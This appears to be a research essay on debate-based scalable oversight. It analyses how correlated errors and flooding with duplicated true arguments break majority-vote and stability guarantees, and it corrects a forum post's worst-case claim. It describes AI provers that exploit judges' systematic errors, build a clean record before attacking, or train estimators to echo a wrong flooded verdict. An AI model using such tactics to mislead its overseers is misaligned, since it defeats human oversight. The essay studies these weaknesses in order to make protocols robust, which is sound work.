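The reliability of a majority vote depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. With 101 votes that are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong when at least 51 votes are wrong. If the errors are independent, this happens less than once in 10³⁸ cases. If all the votes rest on the same source and fail together, it happens 5% of the time, as often as with a single vote.

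The majority can be wrong even more often than a single vote. When all 101 votes fail together, 50 of the errors are surplus, because 51 are enough to make the majority wrong. Suppose instead that exactly 51 votes, chosen at random, fail in 9.9% of cases, and none fail in the rest. Each vote is still wrong only 5% of the time, since 9.9% × 51/101 is 5%, but the majority is wrong 9.9% of the time. No other pattern with the same error rate per vote can produce a higher failure rate, because the 101 votes contain 5.05 errors on average, a wrong majority requires at least 51, and 5.05/51 is 9.9%.

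| Votes | Wrong if independent | Wrong if all fail together | Wrong if bare majorities fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 5% | 9.2% |
| 101 | under 1 in 10³⁸ | 5% | 9.9% |

If the errors are independent, every additional pair of votes makes the majority more reliable. Under the worst possible dependence between errors, each pair instead raises the majority's failure rate, which approaches twice that of a single vote. This worst-case result agrees with de Oliveira and colleagues' argument for relying on the single best source.

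The worst case is still far better than an additive judge's under flooding, where the error has no upper limit. A designer who can accept a 10% failure rate needs to know that each vote is wrong only 5% of the time, but doesn't need to know how the votes are related. Getting the failure rate below 1% without assuming anything about correlation would require individual votes that are wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

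That error rate is hard to guarantee when a prover chooses the questions. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving considers the assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. A prover that writes its own subclaims might learn to find those questions. If it could fill a vote with them, the individual answers would be wrong far more often than average.

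### Is a shared blind spot the worst case?

A 2026 forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, examines what happens to the 2025 voting method when the evidence isn't independent. According to the post, nobody who works on debate protocols had checked this. It describes a shared blind spot, such as a flawed assumption behind all the evidence, that makes all the votes fail together. Each vote is wrong as often as before, so checking votes one at a time doesn't reveal the problem. Adding more votes doesn't lower the failure rate either. If the same blind spot affects evidence in several parts of the argument, a single failure can also make subclaims that looked separate fail together.

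All this is right, and it doesn't contradict Theorem 8.3, because the blind spot violates the theorem's condition. But the author is wrong to call this the worst case for whatever correlation the votes have. When the 101 votes all fail together, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, about half as often as when only bare majorities fail.

The claim comes from a bound on the failure rate that uses only how often each vote is wrong, ε, and the correlation r between the errors of any two votes. Let F be the share of votes that are wrong in a particular case. The average of F is ε. With a very large number of votes, the independent part of the errors averages out, and the variance of F approaches r × ε(1 − ε). The majority fails when F reaches 1/2, which is 1/2 − ε above its average. Cantelli's inequality says that a quantity with variance V exceeds its average by at least t with a probability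 of at most V/(V + t²). The failure rate is therefore at most

rε(1 − ε) / [rε(1 − ε) + (1/2 − ε)²]

For votes that are wrong 5% of the time, this is 0.0475r/(0.0475r + 0.2025), or 19% at a correlation of 1. But votes whose errors have a correlation of 1 are always right or wrong together, so the majority is wrong as often as a single vote, 5% of the time.

The author says that a distribution with only two values of F reaches the bound. This is true up to a point. One value is 1/2, so that half the votes fail together, and the other lies slightly below ε. As the correlation rises, the lower value has to fall, and it reaches zero at a correlation of

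(1/2 − ε) / (1 − ε)

or about 0.47 for an ε of 5%. Half the votes then fail together in 10% of cases, and otherwise none do. The bound is exact up to this correlation. Beyond it, the lower value would have to be negative, and a share of votes can't be. The only way to raise the correlation further is to replace some cases in which half the votes fail with cases in which all of them do. This wastes errors, so the highest possible failure rate falls again.

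For each correlation, the next table compares the bound with the highest possible failure rate and with the failure rate from a blind spot that makes every vote wrong, if the votes otherwise err independently. The figures are for a very large number of votes, each wrong 5% of the time.

| Correlation of errors | Blind spot affecting all votes | Highest possible failure rate | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
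| 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 9/19 (about 0.47) | 2.4% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 7.4% | 15% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 19% |

The blind spot is the worst case only at a correlation of 1, where it is the only possible case. At a correlation of 0.1, a blind spot that affects only half the votes does more than four times as much damage.

The post also uses the effective number of arguments, and correctly says that at a correlation of 0.01, any number of votes is worth at most 100 independent ones. But this figure makes the vote look much safer than it is, because the effective number describes averages, not extreme results such as 50 errors in 100 votes. A hundred independent votes would fail less than once in 10³⁷ cases, whereas the true failure rate at this correlation can be 0.23%.

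As a defence, the author suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and refusing to trust a vote if the bound is too high. This would still work after the correction, since the Cantelli bound is never too low. It helps only if the correlation is below 0.47, because twice the error rate of a single vote is also always an upper limit, and calculating it requires no data about correlation. The author admits that a patient prover could build up a clean record before it attacks. The defence would also need many past debates, and somebody would have to know which votes had been wrong.

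### When every subclaim is true

The revised definition of stability protects against correlated errors about the subclaims, but a flood of copied arguments needn't contain any such errors. In the car example, the twelve copied reviews and the bad inspection are all real, and the only error is in the rule that combines them.

Suppose the claim is that the evidence makes the car more likely to be reliable than not. With twelve copies of the review, the correct probability that the car is reliable is 7.0%, so the claim is false. An honest estimator might give the claim a 5% chance. The prover presents thirteen subclaims, one for each review and one for the inspection, and the agreed rule adds up their evidence strengths. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability close to 100%, because all thirteen are true. The rule then gives an 86.6% probability that the car is reliable and returns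 "true".

The estimator's first answer now looks far too low, and the prover gets almost the largest reward available in that round. The estimator could have avoided this by doubting the review, but the review exists, so the person who judges the last round would find it and side with the prover. The estimator does better if it calls the false claim true from the start. Training would therefore teach it to predict the flooded verdict, just as the additive judge in feature debate leads both debaters to name the same wrong probability.

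Both proofs exclude this case by assumption. Li and colleagues require a rule that always gives the right answer when the answers to the subclaims are right. If the prover defends a false claim, at least one of its subclaim answers must therefore be false, and the random choice can land on it. In the car example, none of the subclaim answers is false, so the opponent never catches the prover, however many times the debate runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same assumption when they replace the rule's result for correct subclaims with the correct answer to the claim.

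The effect of duplicates depends on whether they are true. If a prover repeats a false subclaim fifty times, it only becomes easier to find, since finding any one copy is enough. If the prover repeats a true subclaim, a rule that counts or adds up subclaims gives it too much weight. Stability can make this harder to notice, because an argument made of twelve copies is very stable, and removing any one of them hardly changes the total.

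Li and colleagues want it to be easy for people to check that the rule is right for a given set of subclaims. The rule may also reject a set, and the debater who proposed it then loses. A designer could use this to reject every set of reviews whose sources might overlap. However, somebody would have to recognise the overlap before the debate begins, and the rule would also reject genuine reviews whose authors can't be traced.

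Putting the sources into the subclaims would make better use of the protocol's strengths. Each subclaim could be that a review is favourable and rests on a source that none of the earlier reviews used. A copied review would then make its subclaim false, and the theorems would cover copying. It takes at least eight independent reviews to outweigh the inspection, so with twelve reviews, five subclaims would have to be false to change the verdict. The stability is 12/5, or 2.4.

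If the verdict is wrong, an opponent who picks one of the twelve subclaims at random would find a false one at least 42% of the time. If all twelve reviews reword the same press release, only the first subclaim is true, and the opponent would find a false one 92% of the time. By contrast, a prover who claimed that all 66 pairs of reviews were independent, and had to be, would have an argument with a stability of 66.

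This would also help an estimator that suspects copying but can't prove it. The opponent in an independence challenge has to name a source, whereas the estimator can use a joint distribution to assign a 10% chance that the last eleven reviews all share a source with the first. The estimator's doubt stands unless the prover knows that the reviews have separate authors, in which case it can pick a review and show the judge where it came from.

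Partial overlap fits this scheme less well. A review that might repeat a magazine's verdict is neither wholly new nor a copy. The subclaims would have to state how much each review adds to the earlier ones, for example that the twelfth is worth 1.14 to 1. A person would eventually have to judge whether such a number is right.

A person may also give the wrong answer to the simpler question of whether two arguments share a source. A judge who overlooks the tidy seller, for example, will accept the clean seats and the receipts as separate signs of a reliable car, and the protocol will treat that judgement as true. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if people have a systematic bias. Irving answered that debate is a quick way of evaluating a very large argument, and that such a bias can make that argument wrong before anyone debates it.
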